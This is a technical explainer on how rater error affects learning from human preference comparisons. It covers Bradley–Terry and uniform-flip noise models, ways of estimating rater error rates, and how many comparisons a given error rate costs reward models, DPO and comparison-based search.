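# How learning from human preference comparisons depends on rater noise

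## Preference comparisons and the kinds of error in them

Learning from preference comparisons trains a machine-learning system on judgements of which of two outputs is better. The outputs may be replies from a chatbot, pictures, or short clips of a simulated robot. Each judgement is one preference comparison, made by a rater, who may be a person or another model. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores.

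A rater makes an error by choosing the option with lower utility, where utility is an option's true value by the standard the rater ought to apply. The utility gap, Δ, is the difference in utility between the two options. The error rate, ε, is the share of comparisons in which the rater chooses the worse option, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss. Some results are simpler to state using the edge over chance, p = ½ − ε. Nobody can observe the utility in a real person's head, so much of the research uses simulated raters, which are programs that are given the true utility and make mistakes at a rate the experimenter sets.

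### Three kinds of learner

The first kind fits a reward model, which scores single outputs, and then trains a policy (the learner's rule for acting or answering) to earn high scores. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy produces clips one to two seconds long, people compare pairs of clips, and a training routine refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, all at the same time. A rater may also call two clips equal, which counts as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the system drops the pair. A rater's mistake affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, where correct answers about similar clips can outweigh it.

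Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for language models, skips the separate reward model. Write w for the reply the rater preferred, l for the other, π for the probability the model now gives a reply and π₀ for the probability it gave before training. With σ(x) = 1/(1+exp(−x)), the loss on one comparison is

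−log σ( b · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

Lowering the loss makes w more likely and l less likely, relative to where the model started. The constant b, which the paper writes as β, sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point and is unrelated to the rater's reliability. Each comparison gets the most weight when the model currently ranks the pair the other way. This is sensible when the label is correct, but once the model has learned the right order, a reversed label on that pair gets more weight than a correct one would. The usual loss for reward models has the same property.

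The third kind of learner is a search that keeps whichever option the rater prefers. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, analyse a simple version that adds a random step to the current option, asks the rater once, and moves if the rater prefers the new option. It keeps no scores or record of past answers, so a rater's mistake either moves it to a worse option or makes it miss an improvement. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes a similar search in which a vision-language model rates generated images. It changes one coordinate of the image's description at a time, and whichever image the rater picks becomes the current one. If the rater's noise has the Bradley–Terry form defined below, this procedure is a known sampling method,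 which keeps moving between images and visits better ones more often, but never settles on one.

### Noise models

A noise model gives the probability of a wrong answer for each pair. In the simplest model, uniform flips, the rater errs with the same probability ε on every pair, however clear the choice. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define it as reversing each label in a clean dataset with probability ε. This model describes misreadings and wrong button presses fairly well.

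In the Bradley–Terry model close pairs are harder. The rater picks the better option with probability

1/(1+exp(−βΔ)),

where β, the rationality parameter, says how sharply choices follow utility. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the rater approaches perfection. Notation is a trap here. Im and Li divide the gap by a parameter ω where this formula multiplies by β, and El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues also divide, but call their divisor β, so in their paper a large β means a noisy rater.

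Real raters probably do both. The simulated rater of Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons in robot-control tasks, first draws an answer from the Bradley–Terry model and then reverses it with probability ε₀. The total error rate on a pair with gap Δ is then

ε₀ + (1 − 2ε₀) / (1+exp(βΔ)).

Christiano and colleagues had built the same thing into their learner by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however large the gap. Random answers are right half the time, so the assumed error rate never falls below ε₀ = 5%, even for the most obvious pairs. Lee and colleagues also allow for raters who give too much weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything useful, or declare a tie when the gap falls below a threshold.

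The error probability can also depend on features of the options. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the probability of a flipped preference be any function N of the two clips. Uniform flips are the case where N is constant. In one of their variants, N rises as the clips become more similar. In another, it depends on the size of the joint torques, and a third flips every pair for which the learner's predicted gap is below a cut-off. Their example formula for similarity noise is N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the clips. Taken literally, this makes the rater wrong every time about near-identical clips, whereas a person who cannot tell two clips apart is right half the time.

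*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to compare because the options are close in value from pairs where the difference is large but easy to miss, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Choices split near 50–50 in both cases, so a learner that relies on the Bradley–Terry model infers a small utility gap for both. Xing lets β vary from pair to pair and adds a term for default habits, such as favouring the longer reply or the one shown first.

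### Converting between β and an error rate

Under the Bradley–Terry model the error rate on a single pair is ε = 1/(1+exp(βΔ)). Going the other way, βΔ = ln((1−ε)/ε).

| βΔ | Error rate ε | Edge over chance p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.49 |

An error rate of 10% corresponds to βΔ of about 2.2, and one of 40% to about 0.4.

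Each of these conversions applies to a single gap. A rater with β = 1 is wrong 4.7% of the time on pairs with a gap of 3, 38% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.5, and 21% of the time on an even mixture of the two. A rater's overall error rate therefore depends on the gaps in the pairs as well as on β. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley–Terry noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The rate would be the same if every pair had βΔ = 0.68, but the real set presumably mixed easy pairs with pairs whose labels were nearly random.

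The mixture can also shift during training. As a search approaches an optimum, it proposes options closer in utility to its current one, so the same rater, with the same β, makes more mistakes. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty for noisy search, because answers carry the least information when they are needed to confirm that the search has reached the optimum.

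Two raters with the same error rate can also cause different losses in utility. In the even mixture above, most mistakes under Bradley–Terry noise fall on the close pairs, and choosing the rater's pick loses an average of 0.17 units of utility per comparison. With uniform flips at the same 21% error rate, the average loss is 0.37, because the rater gets the clear pairs wrong as often as the close ones. Researchers who report robustness to "20% noise" should therefore state which kind of noise they mean.

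### Why comparisons do not reveal β by itself

Only the product βΔ appears in the formula, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes this point for a reward that is a weighted sum of several criteria. It removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, and choices on sufficiently varied pairs then determine both the weights and the noise. Adding a constant to all utilities also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues note that for language models the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt.

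A β from one study applies to another only if both measure utility on the same scale. An error rate on a described set of pairs transfers better between studies.

If the rater makes no mistakes, the ambiguity disappears, but the comparisons then reveal only the order of the outcomes and not the distances between them, which is a worse problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, against a safe option worth 0. A perfect rater who compares outcomes prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the distances can be inferred from how often the rater errs on each pair.

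If β varies from pair to pair, the fitted scores can rank the options in the wrong order. Xing constructs three options A, B and C with true utilities 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is correct for every pair, but a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these choices ranks B above A, because B's lopsided win over C raises its score. More data of the same sort would not help, because many combinations of utility, attention and habit produce exactly the same choice probabilities, as Xing proves.

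### Slips, disagreements and near ties

So far the rater has had one true utility to report. With several raters, two of them may name different options and neither be mistaken. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went through two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot replies. Leaving aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or tied, raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. When the researchers read samples of these cases, they traced over 75% of the disagreements to things like length, level of detail or a prompt that allowed two readings. (Their list of causes includes one named "errors", but it means flaws in the replies, which raters notice or weigh differently.)

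Mistakes and differences in taste need different remedies. If raters make mistakes independently, a majority vote removes most of them. On a matter of taste, a majority vote records only the majority's preference, and a developer who counts each dissenting vote as a mistake will overestimate the error rate. Asking the same person twice partly separates the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same reply 59% of the time where their first preference had been slight and 74% where it had been strong. Differences between people cannot explain these reversals. But repetition misses any mistake a rater makes consistently, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's changing state during a session biases many labels in the same direction.

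Labels that contradict a task's reward function may not be errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for two simulated robot-hand tasks contradicted the task's reward 60% and 55% of the time, and treats this as very heavy noise. But random flips cannot push the rate much past 50% in a large sample, so it is more likely that the raters were judging by some standard other than the reward function.

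A third case is the near tie, where the gap between the options is close to zero and the rater's answer is nearly random. Wrong answers here do almost no harm to someone who only wants a good option, but forcing a choice can still distort a reward model's estimate of how strong preferences are. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows this under the assumption that raters split true ties at random. The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) incorporates into DPO two extensions that do, developed by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson in the 1960s and 1970s.

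### Stored labels and fresh answers

The effect of a rater's errors also depends on whether the learner can collect new comparisons. DPO normally trains on a stored dataset, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes as a single realisation of the noise. If the rater reversed a pair, the label stays reversed on every pass through the data, and a large enough model can memorise it. Only correct labels on other, similar pairs can counteract the error. A search that collects a new comparison at every step gets a new draw of the noise each time. One wrong answer may move it to a worse option, but the next comparison may well move it back.

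Results on sorting show how much it matters whether repeating a question gives an independent answer. Suppose a rater compares n items and errs at a constant rate below one half. If repeated answers are independent, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains that asking each question a number of times proportional to log n and taking the majority answer gives a perfect ranking with high probability. If the rater always repeats the first answer, *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can reliably produce a perfect ranking. Even the method with the best guarantee can leave some items out of place by a number of positions that grows like log n.

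Asking about a pair again helps only if the answers vary. For a pair with βΔ = 1, the majority of three independent answers is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 27% for a single answer. A language model that always outputs its most probable answer will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, so its errors persist like those in stored answers, however often the learner asks. The system of Christiano and colleagues combines new and stored answers. It sends people new pairs throughout training, but it also keeps each answer in its database and continues to fit the reward model to it.

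## Estimating the raters' error rate

We can't observe a real person's utilities, so every estimate of the error rate compares the rater's answers with a substitute for the truth. This can be an answer fixed in advance, the same rater's answer on another day, or a second rater's answer. With each substitute, some errors go undetected or some honest answers count as errors, so two tests of the same raters can give very different rates.

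### Pairs with a known answer

The most direct way to estimate a rater's error rate is to include pairs whose better option the experimenter already knows and count the rater's mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, uses such a question to filter out careless raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater as following the Bradley–Terry model when attentive and answering at random otherwise. Under this model, a rater who fails 5% of questions with an obvious answer was guessing on 10% of them.

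A few questions can screen out most raters who guess, but estimating a rater's error rate takes many more. A rater who guesses every answer has a 50% chance of getting one two-option question right and a 3% chance of getting five in a row right. Even with 100 pairs, 20 mistakes are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

The choice of test pairs matters as much as their number. Pairs with an undisputed answer tend to be easy, so errors on them mostly reflect lapses of attention (ε₀ in the mixed noise model), and the estimate misses the errors raters make on close pairs. Drawing test pairs with the same spread of utility gaps as the training pairs avoids this problem. This is feasible in simulated control, where a program can score every clip, but much harder for chatbot replies. Known gaps also make it possible to fit β.

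### The same pair shown twice

Without known answers, an experimenter can show a rater the same pair again and count how often the answers match. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other. They match if both are right, which has probability (1−ε)², or if both are wrong, which has probability ε². The expected agreement is

A = (1−ε)² + ε² = ½ + 2p²,

where p is the edge over chance. Solving for the error rate gives

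ε = ½ · (1 − √(2A − 1)).

| Agreement A | Implied error rate ε |
|---|---|
| 55% | 34% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 73% | 16% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% |

The error rate is a little more than half the rate of disagreement, because when two raters disagree, either one may be wrong. The formula has a second solution, 1−ε, since raters who were wrong 84% of the time would also agree 73% of the time. Choosing the lower solution assumes raters do better than chance.

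In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same reply again in 51 of 75 cases (68%), which implies an error rate of 20%. The same formula gives 29% for preferences that were slight the first time and 15% for strong ones. With only 75 repeats, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. The 20% estimate may also be too high, because someone who switched to "about the same" would count as disagreeing. The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs with a strong preference.

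Experts are inconsistent too. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy at two different times correlated at only 0.61.

Repeating questions underestimates the error rate when raters remember their first answers, which is a reason to wait a few days before asking again. Repeats also miss consistent errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater can give the same answer every time while judging something other than what the developer intended. A rater who changes their answer has not necessarily made a mistake, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and then they have no true preference to misreport.

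Raters' inconsistency does not always average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Repeat tests are even less informative about AI raters. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model scored 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of scores agreed at 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This shows only that the model repeats itself. Its agreement with a second model was 0.80, and its agreement with crowd workers was lower still.

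Swapping the order of the two options is a better test, because a sound judgement should not depend on their order. Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried this with pairs of deliberately similar answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues warned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy. These models are long out of date, but the test is still worth running on any AI rater, including the vision-language models that judge robot clips.

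### The same pair shown to several raters

The formula also applies to two people with the same error rate. If their edges over chance differ, the agreement becomes

A = ½ + 2p₁p₂.

The rate at which two raters disagree equals the first rater's error rate only if the second rater is perfect. If both are better than chance but imperfect, the disagreement rate is higher than the first rater's error rate.

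On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, Zheng and colleagues found that human raters agreed on 81% of pairs, excluding ties. If their errors were independent, each rater was wrong about 11% of the time. Agreement was 63% with ties included, but the formula doesn't apply to that figure because raters had three possible answers, so two raters guessing at random would agree a third of the time.

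Many researchers report Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance. For comparisons in random order, where each side wins about half the time, κ = 2A − 1 and the error rate is ½ · (1 − √κ). This conversion fails when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so κ was zero even though they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs.

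The formula can be badly wrong when its assumptions fail, in either direction.

Agreement between raters understates their error rate when they share a bias. Suppose both raters wrongly prefer a fluent but false answer on 20% of pairs, and on the rest they err independently 5% of the time. They agree on 92% of pairs, which would imply an error rate of 4% if all their errors were independent, but the true rate is 24%. AI raters can easily share a bias. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time. The AI judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026), which marks answers correct or incorrect instead of comparing them, matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8%. If GPT-5.4 had made independent mistakes on 5% of the answers, the two models would have agreed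 on 88%. So either GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes or the two models shared some of their errors.

**Pairs of unequal difficulty.** Agreement depends on the square of the edge over chance, so easy pairs raise it by more than hard pairs lower it. In the even mixture from the previous section, a Bradley–Terry rater is wrong 4.7% of the time on clear pairs and 38% on close ones. Two such raters agree 72% of the time, which implies an error rate of 17%, but the true rate is 21%. The result also depends on which pairs the experimenter picks. In Zheng and colleagues' data, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two chatbots' win rates widened.

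Raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake when a comparison has no single right answer. If 70% of raters consistently prefer concise replies and 30% prefer detailed ones, two random raters agree 58% of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 30%, which is just the size of the minority. These raters would give the same answer every time they repeated a comparison. A large gap between self-agreement and agreement with others therefore suggests differences in taste or stable individual biases.

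When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues also showed them its judgement and asked them to reconsider. People called the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their answer in 34%. Some of those changes presumably corrected slips, but in other cases people may have deferred to a confident explanation.

High reliability in averaged ratings doesn't imply that individual raters are accurate, because even very noisy raters can produce a stable average if there are enough of them. *LLMAdBench*, for example, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of its human data, which shows that the combined preferences are reproducible. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the reliability of all nine combined was 0.996. Even with a correlation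 of 0.967, one person's scores would put about 6% of random pairs in the wrong order if quality and rating errors both follow bell curves.

### Published error rates

Two ranges are often used as typical human error rates, and both need correcting. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) write in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 19–37% of preferences from crowd workers are noisy, citing the MT-bench study. Those figures are rates of disagreement between raters (100 − 81 and 100 − 63), and the higher one includes ties. The 58 raters were mostly graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues considered them more skilled than crowd workers. If the raters' errors were independent, these data imply the 11% error rate above.

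The other range, 12–37%, comes from control tasks. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses it to set the error rates of its simulated raters. The figures are from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown and colleagues, 2019), in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two Atari videos showed better play. Measured against the game's own score, the workers' majority answer was wrong on 12% of pairs in Breakout, 37% in Beam Rider and 41% in Enduro, so the full range is 12–41%.

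These error rates are for the majority of six votes, after the researchers dropped pairs without a clear majority. Single workers probably did worse. If they had erred independently and at the same rate on every pair, a majority error rate of 12% would correspond to a single-worker rate of about 33%, and a majority rate of 37% to a single-worker rate of about 45%. But some pairs probably misled several workers at once, which would put the single-worker rates closer to the majority's.

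Gao and colleagues also list error rates of 15–41% for AI judges and 21–37% for reward models. Most of these come from comparing a model with human labels, so they include the humans' mistakes. The formula A = ½ + 2p₁p₂ can correct for this, where A is the rate of agreement and p₁ and p₂ are the amounts by which each rater's accuracy exceeds ½. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge matched users' strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, an apparent error rate of 40%. If the users themselves were wrong 15% of the time, as their repeated ratings suggest, the judge's own error rate was about 36%, so the users' inconsistency explains little of the mismatch. The AI raters also favoured replies that drew on the user's personal information much more often than the users did.

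| Raters | Reported figure | Yardstick | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly graduate students, chatbot replies (Zheng and colleagues) | 19% without ties, 37% with | Another rater | Disagreement; about 11% error each if independent |
| Crowd workers, Atari videos (Brown and colleagues) | 12–41% | Game score | Error of a majority of six |
| Chatbot users, own queries (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 32% | Own answer three days earlier | Changed answers; about 20% error if independent |
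| AI judge, same queries (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 40% | Users' strong preferences | Mismatch, including users' errors |
| Human labels, robot hand (*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*) | 55% and 60% | Task reward | Contradictions of the reward |

### The Adroit labels

The labels in the last row come from two datasets for Adroit, a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand. In both, the hand manipulates a pen.

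Random slips alone cannot push a rater's underlying error rate above 50%, because a rater who ignores the clips is wrong half the time and any attention to the reward lowers that rate. A rater who is wrong 60% of the time must be responding to something that tends to go with lower reward. Reversing all of that rater's answers would make 60% of them right. An error rate above 50% can arise when raters judge by a different criterion or when someone has swapped the two options in the data file.

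But each dataset has only 100 labels, according to An and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. A rater who tossed a coin would contradict the reward on at least 55 of 100 pairs 18% of the time, and on at least 60 pairs 3% of the time. So the 55% contradiction rate is consistent with answers unrelated to the reward, and the 60% rate is only moderate evidence that raters used a criterion opposed to it. The counts do rule out raters who followed the reward with ordinary lapses, since even a rater with a 40% error rate would almost never reach 60 contradictions.

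Answers unrelated to the reward aren't necessarily careless. An and colleagues trained policies on these same labels, and the policies scored 76 and 75 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. Two standard algorithms with access to the true reward scored between 42 and 54. These results would be surprising if the labels were worthless, but they aren't conclusive. The training data included human demonstrations, and a policy that stays close to good demonstrations can do well even with poor labels.

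Other robot tasks provide clearer evidence. *Preference Transformer* (Kim et al., 2023), the source of the Adroit labels, also compared human answers with the task reward in simulated walking, maze and arm tasks, and found high disagreement in all of them. In one maze example, the reward was higher for the robot closer to the goal, but the person preferred the other robot because the closer one had flipped onto its back. Raters had been told to mark down robots that fell, so the person's answer was right under the instructions.

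The best explanation for the Adroit labels is probably also that the raters used a different criterion, though nobody has shown which one. Anyone who finds an error rate near or above 50% should check the order of the labels and then ask the raters to explain some of their answers before treating the data as noise.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A single rate for a whole group can hide one careless rater among several good ones. If three raters judge the same pairs and err independently, their three rates of agreement are enough to find each one's error rate. Write a₁₂ for the agreement between raters 1 and 2 minus one half, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

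p₁ = √( a₁₂ · a₁₃ / (2a₂₃) ).

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 80% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 68%. Their error rates are then 5%, 16% and 23%.

Chhan and colleagues use a method that extends this idea to larger groups. It codes each answer as +1 or −1 and computes how strongly each pair of raters' answers vary together. If raters err independently, this covariance is proportional to p₁p₂, so the main pattern in the table of covariances (its leading eigenvector) ranks the raters by reliability. The method then takes a vote that gives more weight to more reliable raters. In simulations with 7 to 15 raters, policies trained on these weighted votes usually did better than those trained on simple majorities, especially when error rates varied widely. The same pattern can also reveal a minority of raters who consistently judge by another standard.

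*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table of how often each rater gives each answer when the true preference is A, B or a tie. The procedure alternates between estimating the probability of each true preference for every pair from all the raters' answers, and re-estimating each rater's table as if those probabilities were correct. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best. A rater's score is their average accuracy over the three kinds of pair.

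*E³mo-Bench* (2026), which collects comparisons of emotion in media, estimates raters' reliabilities and the items' scores together. It estimates a separate reliability for each dimension of emotion, since a rater may judge one dimension well and another badly.

All these methods infer the truth from the raters' answers, so a bias that most raters share will look like accuracy, and a rater who avoids it will look unreliable. The resulting estimates can be far off, as in Zheng and colleagues' data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot replies. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with GPT-3.5 on 94% of pairs and with human voters on 87%, while GPT-3.5 agreed with the voters on 83%. The three-rater formula then gives GPT-4 an error rate of 0.3%, which is hard to believe because GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions in the same study. *E³mo-Bench*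 accordingly describes its reliabilities as model estimates, not measured accuracy. Checking such estimates requires some pairs with known answers, including hard ones on which the raters might all make the same mistake.

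## How many more comparisons a given error rate requires

Suppose raters compare replies from two chatbots, A and B, on many prompts. Score each answer +1 if the rater picks B and −1 if the rater picks A, and let m be the average score when nobody makes mistakes. If B's reply is better on 60% of prompts, m is 0.2. Uniform flips at error rate ε change the average to

(1−ε)m − εm = (1−2ε)m.

At a 30% error rate, 0.2 shrinks to 0.08, and B seems to win only 54% of the time. The random variation does not shrink with it: the average of n answers still varies by about 1/√n. To see B's lead as clearly as before, the learner has to increase the number of comparisons by the factor

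1/(1−2ε)² = 1/(4p²).

Here B's lead equals two standard errors after 100 error-free comparisons, but only after 625 with 30% errors.

| Error rate ε | Comparisons required, relative to no errors | Error-free comparisons that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 640 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 360 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 160 |
| 40% | 25 | 40 |
| 45% | 100 | 10 |

Reducing the error rate saves the most comparisons when the rate is high. Going from 40% to 30% cuts the number needed by three quarters, while going from 10% to zero cuts it by about a third. Uncertainty about the error rate can therefore make the number needed very uncertain too. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was compatible with error rates from about 12% to 31%, which would require 1.7 to 6.9 times as many comparisons as with error-free raters.

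Bradley–Terry noise follows a similar law on close pairs. The average score on a pair with a small gap Δ is about βΔ/2, so halving β halves the signal and quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

The law applies to a learner that averages over many answers, each carrying little information. Measurements are needed to determine how much performance a particular language model loses when it trains on a fixed set of flipped labels.

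### Voting on one pair or asking about new ones

If learning depends on getting the right answer for one particular pair, researchers can collect several votes on it and take the majority. With five independent votes at a 30% error rate, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, which is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three votes are wrong (13.2%), exactly four are (2.8%) and all five are (0.2%).

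| Error rate of one vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Votes for an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 10% | 5.8% | 13 |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 31 |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | about 130 |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | about 540 |

Halving the amount by which a rater's accuracy exceeds chance roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, describe this quadratic increase as what is required to simulate a noiseless rater with a noisy one.

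For training, though, it is usually better to collect the same number of answers on different pairs. By the law above, five labels on five different pairs, each with a 30% error rate, are worth 0.16 of an error-free label each, or 0.8 together. A majority vote of five such answers on one pair gives one label with a 16% error rate, which is worth 0.45. The vote loses almost half of the information because a 5–0 result and a 3–2 result produce the same label.

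Collecting several votes per pair can be worthwhile when pairs are expensive to prepare, for example when each one requires a long robot run. At a 30% error rate, five votes per pair are better value than single votes on more pairs once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as one answer. Repeated voting also makes sense for a test set, where someone will rely on each label, and for a model large enough to memorise individual wrong labels.

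This arithmetic assumes independent answers, as *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) does in its definition of a rater. Repeated mistakes limit how far voting can reduce the error rate. A rater who always gets 20% of pairs wrong because of a misunderstanding, and errs independently 12.5% of the time on the rest, has an overall error rate of 30%. Five votes reduce it only to 21%, and no number of votes brings it below 20%.

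Voting can even make the labels less accurate. If a fluent but false reply fools raters 60% of the time, a majority of five will pick it 68% of the time. Using a different rater or swapping the order of the replies may avoid this error. Collecting new pairs may not help, because a learner can pick up a consistent preference for fluency like any other pattern in the data.

### A search that asks once per step

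A learner can search for better options without voting. Noisy-Comparison Random Search, the method of El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues described earlier, asks the rater once about each random candidate and moves to it only if the rater prefers it. The candidate is the current option plus α·s, where α is the step size and each coordinate of s comes from a normal distribution.

A rater who guessed would accept good and bad candidates equally often, and the search would wander. A rater with edge p accepts an improvement with probability at least ½ + p and a deterioration with probability at most ½ − p. Write G for the steepness of the utility at the current option (the length of its gradient), L for a limit on how fast the gradient can change, and k for the number of dimensions that affect utility. The average gain from one step is then at least

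p·α·G·√(2/π) − L·k·α²/2.

The first term is the benefit of moving uphill more often than downhill. The second is a penalty for curvature, since a long random step can overshoot. The step size that maximises this gain is proportional to p, and the gain at that step size is proportional to p². With a 40% error rate, the best step is a fifth as long as with a perfect rater and gains a twenty-fifth as much, which matches the factor of 25 in the first table.

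The search can only climb as far as the best utility, so it cannot stay on steep ground forever. If D is the difference between the best utility and the starting one, then with the best choice of step size the average steepness falls to a target η after at most

π·D·L·k / (p²η²)

comparisons. The bound covers the average over all the options the search visits, so the last one may be steeper.

The number of directions that matter, k, can be far smaller than the number of parameters. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues list an estimated k of 207 for a language model with 355 million parameters on a paraphrase recognition task. The search does not require knowing which directions matter, because moving in the others changes neither the utility nor the rater's answer.

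The search was also run on an artificial problem with 500 dimensions, where k could be set exactly. Reducing the steepness to a tenth of its starting value took 898 comparisons with k = 5 and 14,940 with k = 80, close to the predicted proportional growth. This experiment varied k but not the error rate, so it does not test the factor 1/p².

### Why Bradley–Terry noise hurts most near the optimum

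The bound above requires the same minimum edge on every pair, however close, but under Bradley–Terry noise the edge on a close pair is only about βΔ/4. The square law then implies that a pair with βΔ = 1 requires 4.7 times as many comparisons as it would without errors. The factor is 400 at βΔ = 0.1 and 40,000 at βΔ = 0.01.

Near an optimum, the gaps between compared options shrink because the function is flatter and the search has to take shorter steps to avoid overshooting. Halving the distance to a rounded peak therefore divides the typical gap by four and multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 16. *Statistical Learning and Optimization Based on Comparative Judgments* (Nowak, 2013) illustrates this with two parabolas with minima a distance e on either side of zero. Close to those minima, the gaps are of order e², so each answer gives information of order e⁴ about which parabola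 is the true one. After n answers, the learner cannot tell them apart if e is much smaller than n^(−1/4).

A search that asks only once per step eventually stalls under this noise. For small steps, the average gain is approximately

(α²/4) · (βG² − Lk),

if the utility curves equally, with curvature L, in all k dimensions. Both terms contain α², so shorter steps do not help, and progress stops when G² falls to Lk/β. On a rounded peak, the search then hovers at an average of k/(2β) units of utility below the top. With k = 100 and β = 1, that is 50 units. The sampling method mentioned earlier behaves in the same way.

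Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, obtain a related floor. In their model, each option's quality varies at random every time someone evaluates it, and the rater reports which of the two came out better. Their bound on the average steepness falls roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, but only down to a level that depends on the size of the random variation.

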